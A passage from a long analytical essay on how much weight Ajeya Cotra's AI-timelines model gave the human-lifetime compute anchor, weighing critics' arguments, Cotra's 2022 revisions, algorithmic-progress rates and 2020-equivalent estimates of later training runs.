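| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The multiples are close to Cotra's estimate that a large project would cost two to ten times as much in total as its final run. Her estimate also covers salaries, however, so the companies' full ratios would be higher.

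The estimates are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model and falls to about 12% without it. The figures also measure spending, not FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

The final run can also shrink while the search grows. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but the total computation behind it was probably larger because OpenAI's research spending was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic's spending has grown too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went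 to training, research and internal use. The filing doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

A search that costs ten times as much as the final run is tiny compared with evolution's, which took 1e17 times as much computation as a childhood. But these companies were improving methods that already worked, so their spending shows that people can refine a known learning algorithm cheaply. It is much weaker evidence of what discovering a new one would cost. It also leaves out the decades of academic research that the companies built on.

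Copying an existing design may be even cheaper. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to test it properly. Researchers trying to copy the brain would have a similar advantage, since they know that a solution exists and can examine it, but working out the brain's design from living tissue is much harder than studying a competitor's model.

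OpenAI's spending also gives a rough idea of how many full-sized experiments a company could run. Suppose that a chip capable of 1e15 FLOP per second works at 25% of its peak and costs $2 an hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu use. A dollar then buys about 4.5e17 FLOP, and the $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs buys 2e27. If the chips reach 5% of their peak during experiments, the same money buys 4e26.

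That is enough for between 400 and 2,000 runs the size of a human childhood in one year. If each run takes 1e27 FLOP, the lifetime anchor's original median, it is enough for two at most. Researchers would have to test nearly all their ideas on much smaller models, so they would find it very hard to discover a learning rule whose advantages appeared only in a brain-sized network.

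## The case that the anchor deserved more weight

Some of Cotra's advisers disagreed with the low weight. Her report says they were fairly confident that its probabilities were too low, partly because they would have given more weight to the anchors that require the least computation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, quotes this passage in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He adds that several people he knows read the analysis and arrived at medians of 15 years or less.

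### An even spread over the orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, was puzzled when he reread Cotra's report and saw that the lifetime anchor got only 5%. She had already raised the lifetime figure by three orders of magnitude, which he took to be an allowance for the priors and other advantages that people inherit from evolution.

He compared this with a deliberately naive calculation. He took evolution's 1e41 FLOP as a loose upper limit and spread 85% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the largest training run so far and that limit. This gave each order of magnitude about 5% and the lifetime anchor's range about 25%.

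His arithmetic is correct. AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and 1e41 are 18 orders of magnitude apart, so each order of magnitude gets 4.7%. The lifetime anchor's median after the affordability update is 1e28, five orders of magnitude above AlphaStar, so the range up to it gets 24%. But the result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Probability per order of magnitude | Probability of a requirement between 1e23 and 1e28 FLOP |
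|---|---|---|
| 85% spread evenly from 1e23 to 1e41 | 4.7% | 24% |
| The same, after Cotra's affordability update | 5.2% above 1e27, less below | 16% |
| 85% spread evenly from 1e23 to 1e35 | 7.1% | 35% |

The last row is closer to what Kokotajlo believes. In a comment on *AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022), which collects the main replies to Cotra's report, he said the closest he had come to a public rebuttal was his essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He thinks 1e35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more than the training runs of 2020, would probably be enough for transformative AI. Cotra put the chance that it would be enough at about 50%.

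Comparing Kokotajlo's naive 25% with Cotra's 5% exaggerates their disagreement, because his figure is the probability of a range and hers is a weight on a hypothesis. Her model must give the same range a total probability of less than 8%. At the model's own rates of progress, 1e28 FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute would cost less than $1 billion in 2030, which it assumes a project could pay, and it gives only an 8% chance that TAI is affordable by then. His figure is therefore between three and five times hers.

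Spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude is a reasonable way to start when one has no idea how large a number is, since it favors no particular scale. But repeating the calculation for 2010 shows a weakness. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest training runs around then used about 1e13 FLOP, which is 28 orders of magnitude below 1e41, with 3% assigned to each. A forecaster using this method in 2010 would have given a 30% chance that TAI would arrive by the time training runs reached 1e23 FLOP. One failed forecast at 30% proves little, but few people who had used the AI systems of 2010 would have gone that high.

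The method goes wrong there because it doesn't account for how capable current models are. Cotra's continuity argument is that if they are far from transformative, and abilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, the next few orders of magnitude should get less than an even share of the probability. A similar objection at the other end of the range supports Kokotajlo. Engineers have several advantages over natural selection, so the probability should start falling well before 1e41, which leaves more for everything below.

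The affordability update lowers his starting estimate from 24% to 16%, which would have to fall by more than half again to get below 8%, as Cotra's figure does. The case for that further reduction has to come from the amount of data machines need, the cost of finding a learning algorithm, and the lack of anything close to transformative AI in 2020.

Kokotajlo's objection to the thousandfold increase is strongest against the data argument, part of which Cotra may have counted twice. It is weaker against the search argument, because little of the increase was meant to cover the compute needed to supply what babies inherit.

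### Birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo also argues that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence that TAI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient things even when a simple, inefficient design would work almost as well for human purposes. Someone who thought flying machines were far off because nobody knew how to build a flapping wing would have been wrong.

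This is a good reply to anyone who thinks researchers must understand the brain first. It gives less evidence about how much computation they will need. The planes in the analogy are simple and inefficient, and an AI system could be inefficient by needing far more training than a child does. If it needed a million times more, the analogy would still hold, but the lifetime anchor would be much too low. Kokotajlo claims only to provide weak evidence that the lifetime figure is a reasonable anchor.

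### Ranking brains and machines by computation

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, an independent writer on brains and AI, made a much stronger claim, giving about a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He based this on a model with a single main variable, which is the computation used to train an artificial network or the computation an animal's brain does before it matures. Cannell ranked a set of brains, brain regions and artificial networks by ability, and argued that this variable predicts the order well.

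| System | Computation during learning (FLOP) | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 1e17 | Navigate and forage |
| Cat | 2e21 | Hunt, play |
| Raven | 2e22 | Use tools, plan |
| VPT, an OpenAI model trained on video | 5e22 | Craft diamond tools in the game Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | Many language tasks |
| Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model | 6e23 | Many language tasks |
| Language areas of the human brain | 1e24 | Human language |
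| Whole human brain | 1e25 | General intelligence |

His total for the human brain is ten times Cotra's lifetime figure because he puts the brain at 1e16 FLOP per second. He predicted AI about as capable as a raven between 2016 and 2024 and as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032. He estimated that the forthcoming generation of Nvidia chips could do 1e25 FLOP for a few tens of millions of dollars.

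The lifetime anchor depends on how much computation a machine needs to learn what a brain learns with a given amount. Only comparisons between a machine and a brain are evidence about that, so most of the ranking doesn't help decide how much weight the anchor deserves. Most of it compares brains with other brains or machines with other machines, and it is unsurprising that a raven's brain does more computation than a bee's, or that GPT-3 took more to train than earlier networks.

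VPT is the most contested of these. Cannell placed it between a cat and a raven in ability. An organizer of a Minecraft competition for AI systems rated it well below a cat, and persuaded him to withdraw a claim that it played as well as expert humans. Training VPT took 25 times as much computation as a cat's brain performs while maturing. If the organizer is right, machines need more than 25 times as much computation as brains to reach the same ability. That would damage Cannell's forecast, which depends on a small ratio, but the lifetime anchor already allows for a ratio of a thousand.

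Cannell also argues that Cotra's neural-network anchors fail when applied to abilities that machines already have. He ranked CLIP, an OpenAI image-recognition model trained with 1e21 FLOP, above an owl monkey's visual cortex, which by his figures has about 2e11 synapses. For a network of that size, Cotra's formula, with one-second examples and one FLOP per synapse per second, gives about 4e23 FLOP, several hundred times more than CLIP needed.

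That would be a serious problem for the formula, but the case for overturning Cotra's trend depends heavily on a judgement about how much of vision CLIP had mastered. Cannell compares CLIP with human vision on image classification, which he says seems to involve only about a tenth of the neurons used for vision. Cutting the network to a tenth of the size divides the formula's answer by 10^1.8, or about 63, and shrinks the gap to a factor of six. Cannell thinks machine performance on other visual tasks follows its performance on classification, in which case the larger gap is the right one.

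### Whether children really get less data

The same model contains a reply to the data objection. GPT-3 got over 2,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old, but Cannell counts bits instead. He estimates that a person takes in about 1e16 bits by age 30, mostly through the eyes, which is 2,000 times the 5e12 bits in GPT-3's training text.

He also finds that the amount of data roughly matches the capacity of the learner, in brains as well as in artificial networks. A brain can store about 1e15 bits and GPT-3 about 3e12. This is close to the data trend that Cotra relied on, in which larger models also need more data. The remaining question is how much compute it takes to process that much data.

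Suppose a brain-sized model learned only from text. At three tokens per subjective second and ten bits per token, it would take in 30 bits a second and need about 3e13 subjective seconds to get 1e15 bits. At 1e16 FLOP per second, that comes to 3e29 FLOP, far above the lifetime figure and close to the extrapolation from GPT-3. A child needs much less computation because its eyes deliver perhaps 1e7 bits a second. Cannell's reply works only if a machine can learn from a similarly rich stream, and if a bit of vision teaches about as much as a bit of text.

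The second condition is doubtful. In a discussion under Cotra's 2022 update, a commenter who made much the same argument conceded that visual data is far more redundant than text, because text partly summarizes what people have seen. The commenter also cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and still became a writer, as evidence that there is a limit to how much human ability depends on those senses. So the count in bits weakens the claim that children learn from very little, but it probably overstates how much useful information they get.

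Another commenter there drew a different conclusion from the 2022 research on language models, which found that data should grow in proportion to model size. An animal can't easily get more data, because that would take a longer life or faster senses. Evolution may therefore have given people brains that are too large for the amount they experience, meaning a smaller network trained for longer would reach the same ability with less computation. If so, a machine would need less computation than a human brain performs during childhood.

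This argument supports the small-model route to the lifetime anchor, which Cotra thought unlikely. One reply was that people outperform language models on many tasks after hearing only a few billion words, so the laws fitted to those models may not describe brains at all. Another was that a small model trained for a long time might match a person's present skills but learn new ones more slowly. That would matter if TAI has to learn unfamiliar work quickly, but much less if it only has to do the work it trained on.

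### Cheap experiments at the scale of a childhood

In 2025, a forum commenter gave another reason to take the anchor seriously, even if progress in language models stalls. A training run of 3e23 FLOP, which the commenter took as roughly the computation in a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. The commenter concluded that researchers could try many ideas at full scale, so most of the lifetime anchor's probability would fall within the next ten years.

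The claim about timing is roughly right. The quoted prices imply about 1.5e18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, 1e19 in 2030 and nearly 7e19 in 2035 if the trend continues. A $100 billion training run in 2035 would then reach almost 7e30 FLOP. On the bell-curve approximation, that covers about two thirds of the anchor's distribution, even with no improvement in algorithms since 2020. But companies had already met some of those requirements by 2025, so not all of that probability can fall in the following decade.

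The timing of the anchor's probability doesn't determine how much weight the anchor should get. At a weight of 5%, two thirds of the anchor's probability is only about three percentage points. The commenter put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20% even if current progress fizzled. The lifetime anchor would need a weight of about 30% to account for all of that, but the commenter was also counting on much more computation and research effort in general.

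The best objection in the thread was that neuroscience is an old field and has not yet found the brain's core learning algorithm, if there is one. Without the success of language models, the critic saw no compelling reason to expect a much better approach within five or ten years. Cheap experiments help, because for most of the field's history nobody could afford to test a candidate algorithm at the scale of a human childhood, but somebody still has to come up with the right algorithm. The critic also asked why the compute requirement should be near the lifetime anchor rather than closer to the evolution anchor on a logarithmic scale. The commenter put some weight on both, but less on evolution because it seemed extremely inefficient.

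### Hobbhahn's weights

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, went further than most critics by rerunning Cotra's model with different inputs. He produced a best guess, an aggressive version, and a version meant to reflect his overall view.

| | Cotra (2020) | Best guess | Aggressive | Own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Short-horizon anchor | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
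| Medium-horizon anchor | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Long-horizon anchor | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Model's processing compared with a brain's (median) | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times | 0.6 times |
| Years for algorithms to double in efficiency | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Median year | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |

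The weights in each column add up to 90%, so he kept Cotra's 10% chance that none of the anchors is large enough. In his best guess, he moved a total of 16 percentage points from the genome and evolution anchors to the other four. If he had shared them out in proportion to Cotra's weights, the lifetime anchor would have risen only to about 6%. He gave it four points more than that because he had a higher opinion of the anchor itself.

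His assumption about model size may matter more than the extra weight. His best guess is that a transformative model would do about 30 times less processing than Cotra estimates. Under her rule that training compute grows as the 1.8 power of processing, this divides the requirement for the neural-network anchors by about 500. The short-horizon median falls from 1e31 to about 2e28 FLOP, nearly the same as the lifetime median, so it hardly matters which of the two anchors gets the probability. In the aggressive version, the short-horizon median falls below the lifetime median.

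Hobbhahn also advises readers to look only at the resulting dates in the last column, not the weights, because he adjusted the weights to allow for things the model leaves out, such as wars, pandemics and unknown problems. The 10% and 16% in the other two columns are therefore better evidence of what he thought of the lifetime anchor than the 10% in the last.

Hobbhahn says he listed his disagreements with Cotra first, without selecting the ones that shortened the forecast, and then found that they did. In December 2023, he added a note that he now expected things to move faster than in his aggressive version, with a median of 2030 or earlier. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues instead that correcting the same model gives a wider and later distribution.

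### What Cotra changed in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median for TAI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post about the update, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022), noted that she also gave about 15% by 2030. Cotra lists many changes to her thinking, but raising the lifetime anchor's weight is not among them.

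Cotra's most important change was to lower the bar for TAI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research itself, since the resulting systems could then develop better ones that automate the rest of science. A model for that narrower job could be smaller, and it could learn from short examples because a great deal of code is available and programming offers quick feedback.

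This removed much of Cotra's reason for thinking that training had to produce an efficient learner. She still expected AI systems to learn new skills much more efficiently one day, but now thought this would probably come after less efficient coding models had greatly sped up research. The change weakens the argument that a training run must include something like evolution's search, and it makes low compute requirements more likely in general. It gives less support to the lifetime anchor in particular, because that anchor describes a machine that learns almost as efficiently as a child, and she had concluded that the first transformative models might not need to learn that efficiently.

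She made this change by adding an anchor called "GPT-N", which covers scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain. Its training examples last about one subjective second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor. By the earlier calculations for a brain-sized model, such a run takes between 4e29 and 7e30 FLOP, so the new anchor sits between the lifetime and short-horizon medians. This shifted probability toward training that needs less compute, but not to the lifetime anchor.

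Cotra also explained what would change her mind about sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs. Her examples were a model that performs well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime, and a model that trains on many video games and then learns an unfamiliar one decently in a few hours. She had seen neither. Some people cited EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. She replied that it spent those hours learning basic facts, such as that the paddle moves left and right, which a person would see in 15 to 60 seconds.

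Another correction slightly strengthens the case against the lifetime anchor. Cotra concluded that she had underestimated the computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. A company with $10 billion could therefore have bought about 1e28 FLOP, not the 1e27 she had assumed. If the affordability update depends on what companies could pay, its cutoff should move up by the same factor. On the bell-curve approximation, the lifetime anchor then loses about 42% of its original probability instead of 35%, which would lower a 5% weight to about 4.5%. Cotra doesn't draw this conclusion.

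Her update included a figure close to what Kokotajlo was asking about. She guessed there was about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion, and said this figure had necessarily risen as her forecast moved toward cheaper training. It isn't a weight on the lifetime anchor, because by the time anyone spends the money, $10 billion would buy more computation and better algorithms than in 2020. But it shows that she could take cheap TAI more seriously without finding the childhood comparison any more convincing.

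### Evidence that would favor the anchor

Several forecasters argued in 2022 that recent progress had undermined the reasons for the low weight. One cited PaLM, Google's large language model, and said it was no longer clear that the methods of the time were so inefficient. Models could now often learn a task from a few examples, and training them differently with the same amount of data and computation might make them much more capable. The forecaster therefore dropped the penalty that Cotra had applied to the anchor in advance. A critic replied that bees can also learn from a few examples, so this ability says little about how close a system is to human intelligence.

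According to a longer reply in the same discussion, a forecaster who gives the lifetime anchor a high weight expects AI to do well soon on tasks that take people a few minutes. A forecaster who accepts Cotra's original weights expects this too, because short tasks need only short training examples. Improvement on such tasks is therefore no reason to prefer either view.

According to this reply, the views differ over what happens once a model is excellent at short tasks. On the first, the model needs almost no further training to plan over long periods, just as a person can follow one thought with another for as long as necessary. On Cotra's original view, it still needs much more training before it can plan over weeks or months. Evidence for the first view would be models progressing from short tasks to long ones with surprisingly little extra training on the long ones. The reply says this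 is hard to judge, because Cotra's model assumes some such progress and doesn't predict how much there should be at each stage.

The writer thought the available evidence favored Cotra. If learning short tasks well were enough for long-term planning, evolution would have missed an easy way to make bees and mice into planners. Others answered that gradient descent may be a better learning method than any a brain can run, and that a model trained on the internet gets more varied training data than any animal. They also noted that step-by-step reasoning helps larger models more, which they took as weak evidence that short skills combine into longer ones.

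This test is better at distinguishing short horizons from long ones than at distinguishing the lifetime anchor from the short-horizon anchor, its closest alternative. If long tasks turn out to take little computation to learn, the short-horizon anchor gains at least as much support as the lifetime anchor. To favor the lifetime anchor in particular, a model would have to become transformative with less computation than a brain-sized network would need if its training data followed the usual trend, or learn from roughly as much data as a child gets. Cotra's example of a model trained on a lifetime's worth of words is a better test of that.

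Forecasters have since moved toward directly measuring how AI performs on long tasks. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) revises the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. The model estimates the compute this requires from METR's measurements on coding tasks. Forecasters using this method can extrapolate from the abilities of existing models, so they don't need to decide how much weight the human lifetime anchor deserves.

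### Karnofsky's reply

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still thinks it useful. He says the model assumes that developers will build TAI by brute-force trial and error and that computation is the only serious obstacle, and he expects neither to be true. He also says that a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could bring TAI much sooner than the model implies. He uses the results to decide which probabilities he would find hard to defend.

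| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

The lifetime anchor has little effect on the last two rows. Karnofsky bases them mainly on the training runs companies will be able to afford, including runs with brain-sized models on very demanding tasks by 2060 and runs with as much computation as evolution used by 2100. If those runs would be enough, the bound depends little on whether a much smaller run would be too.

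This is a reasonable defense against the charge that Cotra assumed a particular way of building AI. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) makes that charge most forcefully, and argues that her estimates would not apply to whatever method succeeds first. The defense does much less to answer Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn, who accept the framework but dispute how she divided the probability within it. That division matters most for the years before 2036.

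Karnofsky writes that some AI researchers he knows think the report underrates its more aggressive anchors, and that he could sympathize with a probability as high as 40% to 50% by 2036. Hobbhahn's best guess has a median of 2036, which puts it at the top of that range. Cannell's 75% by 2032 is far above it. Karnofsky stops at 50% because long tasks may need long training examples, because researchers may need more than 15 years to assemble the right data and training environments, and because he sees no particular reason to expect a completely new approach in that time.

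Karnofsky also says that most of his case against shorter timelines comes down to a lack of strong arguments for them, plus a burden of proof on anyone who predicts such a large change. He differs most from Kokotajlo here. Karnofsky wants the method to move people from the common view that TAI is nowhere near, so he needs an argument for each increase in the near-term probability. Kokotajlo starts by treating every order of magnitude alike, so he needs an argument for each reduction below about 25%. Cotra began with equal weights for the anchors, which matches neither approach, but she too applied what Karnofsky calls a generic burden of proof when she turned the model's results into a forecast. Two people could therefore agree about AlphaStar, GPT-3 and the spending of every large company in 2020 and still choose quite different weights, because they disagreed about which changes needed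 an argument.

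## How much the weight mattered, and what training runs since 2020 show

Most people who argued over the lifetime anchor's weight cared about when TAI would arrive. In Cotra's model, a higher weight would have changed the forecast for 2030 considerably but the median year only slightly. She made a larger error about how fast algorithms improve, and that rate also determines how to interpret the training runs since 2020.

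### Five, ten or twenty-five percent

If one lumps together everything except the lifetime anchor, the mixture formula has only two terms:

P(Y) = w × s(Y) + (1 − w) × o(Y)

Here w is the lifetime anchor's weight, s(Y) is the share of its distribution that a project could afford by year Y, and o(Y) is the average share for everything else, including the 10% for "none of these".

The model's assumptions give a rough value of s for 2030. Spending on one training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, reaching about $5.7 billion in 2030. A dollar buys 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and 1.6e18 in 2030. Better algorithms add a factor of seven for this anchor, so the 2020-equivalent compute is about 7e28 FLOP. That is somewhat above the lifetime median of 1e28, so s should be a little over half. The symmetrical bell curve used earlier gives 45%, because it puts the median after the affordability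 update too high. One half is a fair compromise. The lifetime anchor then accounts for 2.5 of the model's 8 percentage points for 2030, and o is about 6%.

The same steps for 2050 give about 2e34 FLOP, which covers roughly 90% of the lifetime distribution, and o is about 45%.

| Lifetime weight | Chance that TAI is affordable by 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 10% | 49% |
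| 25% | 17% | 56% |

Raising the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% to 25%, about what Kokotajlo's naive calculation gave to the anchor's range, adds nine percentage points to the forecast probabilities for both 2030 and 2050. That doubles the 2030 figure but raises the 2050 figure by only a fifth, because by then many of the other anchors are within reach too. The median moves from 2052 to the second half of the 2040s. Dropping the anchor entirely would have lowered the 2030 figure to about 6%.

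In the table, the extra weight comes from all the alternatives in proportion. If all 20 extra points came from the evolution anchor and "none of these", which contribute almost nothing by 2030, the figure would be 18%. If they came from the short-horizon anchor, it could be as low as 13%. Raising the lifetime anchor's weight therefore increases the figure less for a forecaster who thinks of it as a lower-compute version of the short-horizon anchor.

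The weight also matters more when the other inputs are pessimistic. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 forecasters. Some were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years. With their inputs, the model gives 3% by 2030 and a median of about 2090. By the same rough method, the lifetime anchor supplies about half of that 3%, compared with less than a third of Cotra's 8%, because most of the compute the other anchors require is still out of reach by 2030.

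Those inputs have proved inaccurate. The superforecasters' median forecast was that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. At 7e17 FLOP per dollar, that buys 2.5e25 FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about that much compute in 2022, the year of the tournament.

### The second discount

Besides giving the lifetime anchor a low weight, Cotra assumed it would benefit less from algorithmic progress. In the fourth document of her report, she set a rate of progress and a limit on total progress for each anchor. The lifetime anchor got the slowest rate and shared the lowest limit with the short-horizon anchor.

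| Anchor | Years for the requirement to halve | Total room for improvement (OOM) | Year the room runs out | The same, at a threefold gain every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 2 | 2043 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 3 | 2 | 2040 | 2024 |
| Genome | 3 | 3 | 2050 | 2026 |
| Medium horizon | 2 | 3 | 2040 | 2026 |
| Long horizon | 2 | 4 | 2047 | 2028 |
| Evolution | 2 | 5 | 2053 | 2030 |

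The last two columns are calculated from the two before them. Threefold a year is close to the rate researchers have measured since. In the passage Hadshar quotes, Cotra gives the same reason she gave Filan, which is that an anchor requiring little computation leaves less room for improvement.

That makes sense for an anchor close to some limit, but the lifetime anchor isn't obviously close to one. Its median after the affordability update is ten thousand times the computation a brain does by age 32. After all the progress Cotra allows, the median in 2100 is 1e26 FLOP, still a hundred times the brain's figure. Anyone who thinks childhood is the right comparison should think more than two orders of magnitude of progress are available in principle, since every child learns with 1e24 FLOP. The defense would be that a child inherits the results of evolution's search, which developers can't easily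 copy. In that case, the difficulty of the search both lowered the anchor's weight and slowed its assumed progress.

The discount has very little effect in Cotra's own model. If the lifetime requirement halved every two years, like the medium-horizon one, algorithmic progress would reduce it by a factor of 32 by 2030 instead of seven. That would bring about another 7% of the lifetime distribution within reach. At a weight of 5%, the forecast for 2030 would rise by less than half a percentage point. The limit has no effect before 2043, and by then the anchor has little probability left to contribute. Both assumptions become important only if algorithms improve much faster than Cotra expected.

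### How fast algorithms improved

They did improve much faster. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bases his 2026 retrospective largely on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox graded a related model by Tom Davidson, who updated Cotra's framework in 2023 to allow for AI systems speeding up AI research. That change alone moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold. Their forecasts of spending growth and falling prices were close, but they left out the lengthening of training runs and expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year.

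The gap between 10.7 and 3.6 is a factor of three each year, which compounds to about 230 over five years. Algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved to 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because she thought a vague, general ability would be harder to improve than a narrow benchmark. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency rises much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. The adjustment made her estimate worse, but removing it would close only about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3, because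 a halving every 16 months is a gain of 1.7 times a year.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist identified this as a weakness at the time. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn guessed a faster rate of algorithmic progress, though even his aggressive version allowed at most a factor of two a year. He also argued that the model should have used distributions for such rates instead of single numbers. An uncertain rate would have given more probability to early dates, even with the same anchors.

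Alexander concludes that the choice of anchors matters little. He argues that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the estimates, since the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. A rough check supports him on the median. Under Cotra's assumptions, a project could afford that anchor's 3e34 FLOP in about 2044, eight years before the median of the full mixture, and part of the difference comes from dropping the 10% weight on "none of these".

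The claim doesn't extend to the near term. At the rates the model assumes, the 2020-equivalent compute for the medium-horizon anchor is about 3e29 FLOP in 2030, five orders of magnitude below its median. By then, compute for the lifetime anchor has already passed that anchor's median. Most of the 8% for 2030 comes from the anchors that Alexander would drop.

The effect of correcting the rate of progress in Cotra's model depends heavily on her limits on total efficiency gains. Suppose efficiency triples every year from 2020 while spending and prices follow her assumptions. Without a limit, the 2020-equivalent compute in 2030 is about 5e32 FLOP, well past the short-horizon median. Her limit of two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors reduces this to 9e29, about ten times her original figure.

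### Training runs in 2020 terms

Comparing a later training run with Cotra's anchors means converting it into 2020-equivalent compute first. Epoch AI does much the same in a forecasting model of its own, where it calls the result effective FLOP. The formula is:

2020-equivalent compute = FLOP of the run × (yearly gain in efficiency)^(years since 2020)

AI companies seldom publish the size of their runs, so the figures below are mostly outside estimates. The conversion counts whole years from 2020.

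| Training run | Year | FLOP | 2020-equivalent at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | 3e23 | 3e23 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5e24 | 2e25 | 9e25 |
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 2e25 | 2e26 | 7e26 |
| Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI | 2025 | 5e26 | 1e29 | 4e30 |

The unconverted figure for 2025 is close to what Cotra expected. Her model has a company spending $1 billion that year at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 4e26 FLOP. The match is partly luck, since in 2022 she raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, and at that rate a run of Grok 4's size would cost about $130 million.

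After conversion, the run is far ahead of the forecast. At three times a year it is worth 1e29 FLOP, which is above the lifetime median of 1e28 and slightly more than Cotra's model expected any project to afford by 2030. At six times a year it is within a factor of three of the short-horizon median of 1e31. A run of the same size in 2026 would be worth 4e29 at the slower rate and 2e31 at the faster one, the latter above the short-horizon median. Runs of this size are also becoming common. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

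These results depend on the efficiency rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of around three times a year from the prices of open models. Dario Amodei, one of Cotra's advisors and now the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it was about four times a year. At these rates, Grok 4 comes to between 9e28 and 5e29 FLOP. Six times a year is therefore a generous assumption.

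MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. For each level of ability, it takes the models that set a new low for the computation used to reach that level, and fits a trend to how quickly the amount fell. Compounded over five years, a 60-fold yearly gain would make Grok 4's training equivalent to 4e35 FLOP with 2020 methods, more than the medium-horizon median. But the estimate covers the time after some company has first shown that a level is reachable, when others can copy what worked. It is therefore a poor guide to how much computation somebody with only 2020 methods would have needed to get there first.

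Even the agreed rate may overstate or understate how many 2020 FLOP a newer model is worth. Epoch AI attributes the threefold yearly fall in development costs partly to better data and partly to new training techniques. Cotra's definition of the 2020 requirement already gives researchers a few years to assemble data, so it might already include some of that gain. But some advances may have made possible what no amount of computation could have achieved with 2020 methods. Cotra called such advances breakthroughs and considered them separately from steady progress. If training models to reason step by step was one, no finite number of 2020 FLOP would match a 2025 model.

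Her limit on progress would also matter. If the lifetime requirement could fall by at most a factor of 100, the 2025 run would count as at most 5e28 against that anchor, whatever the yearly rate of progress. That would still exceed the lifetime median, but only by a factor of five.

### What the runs imply about the 5 percent

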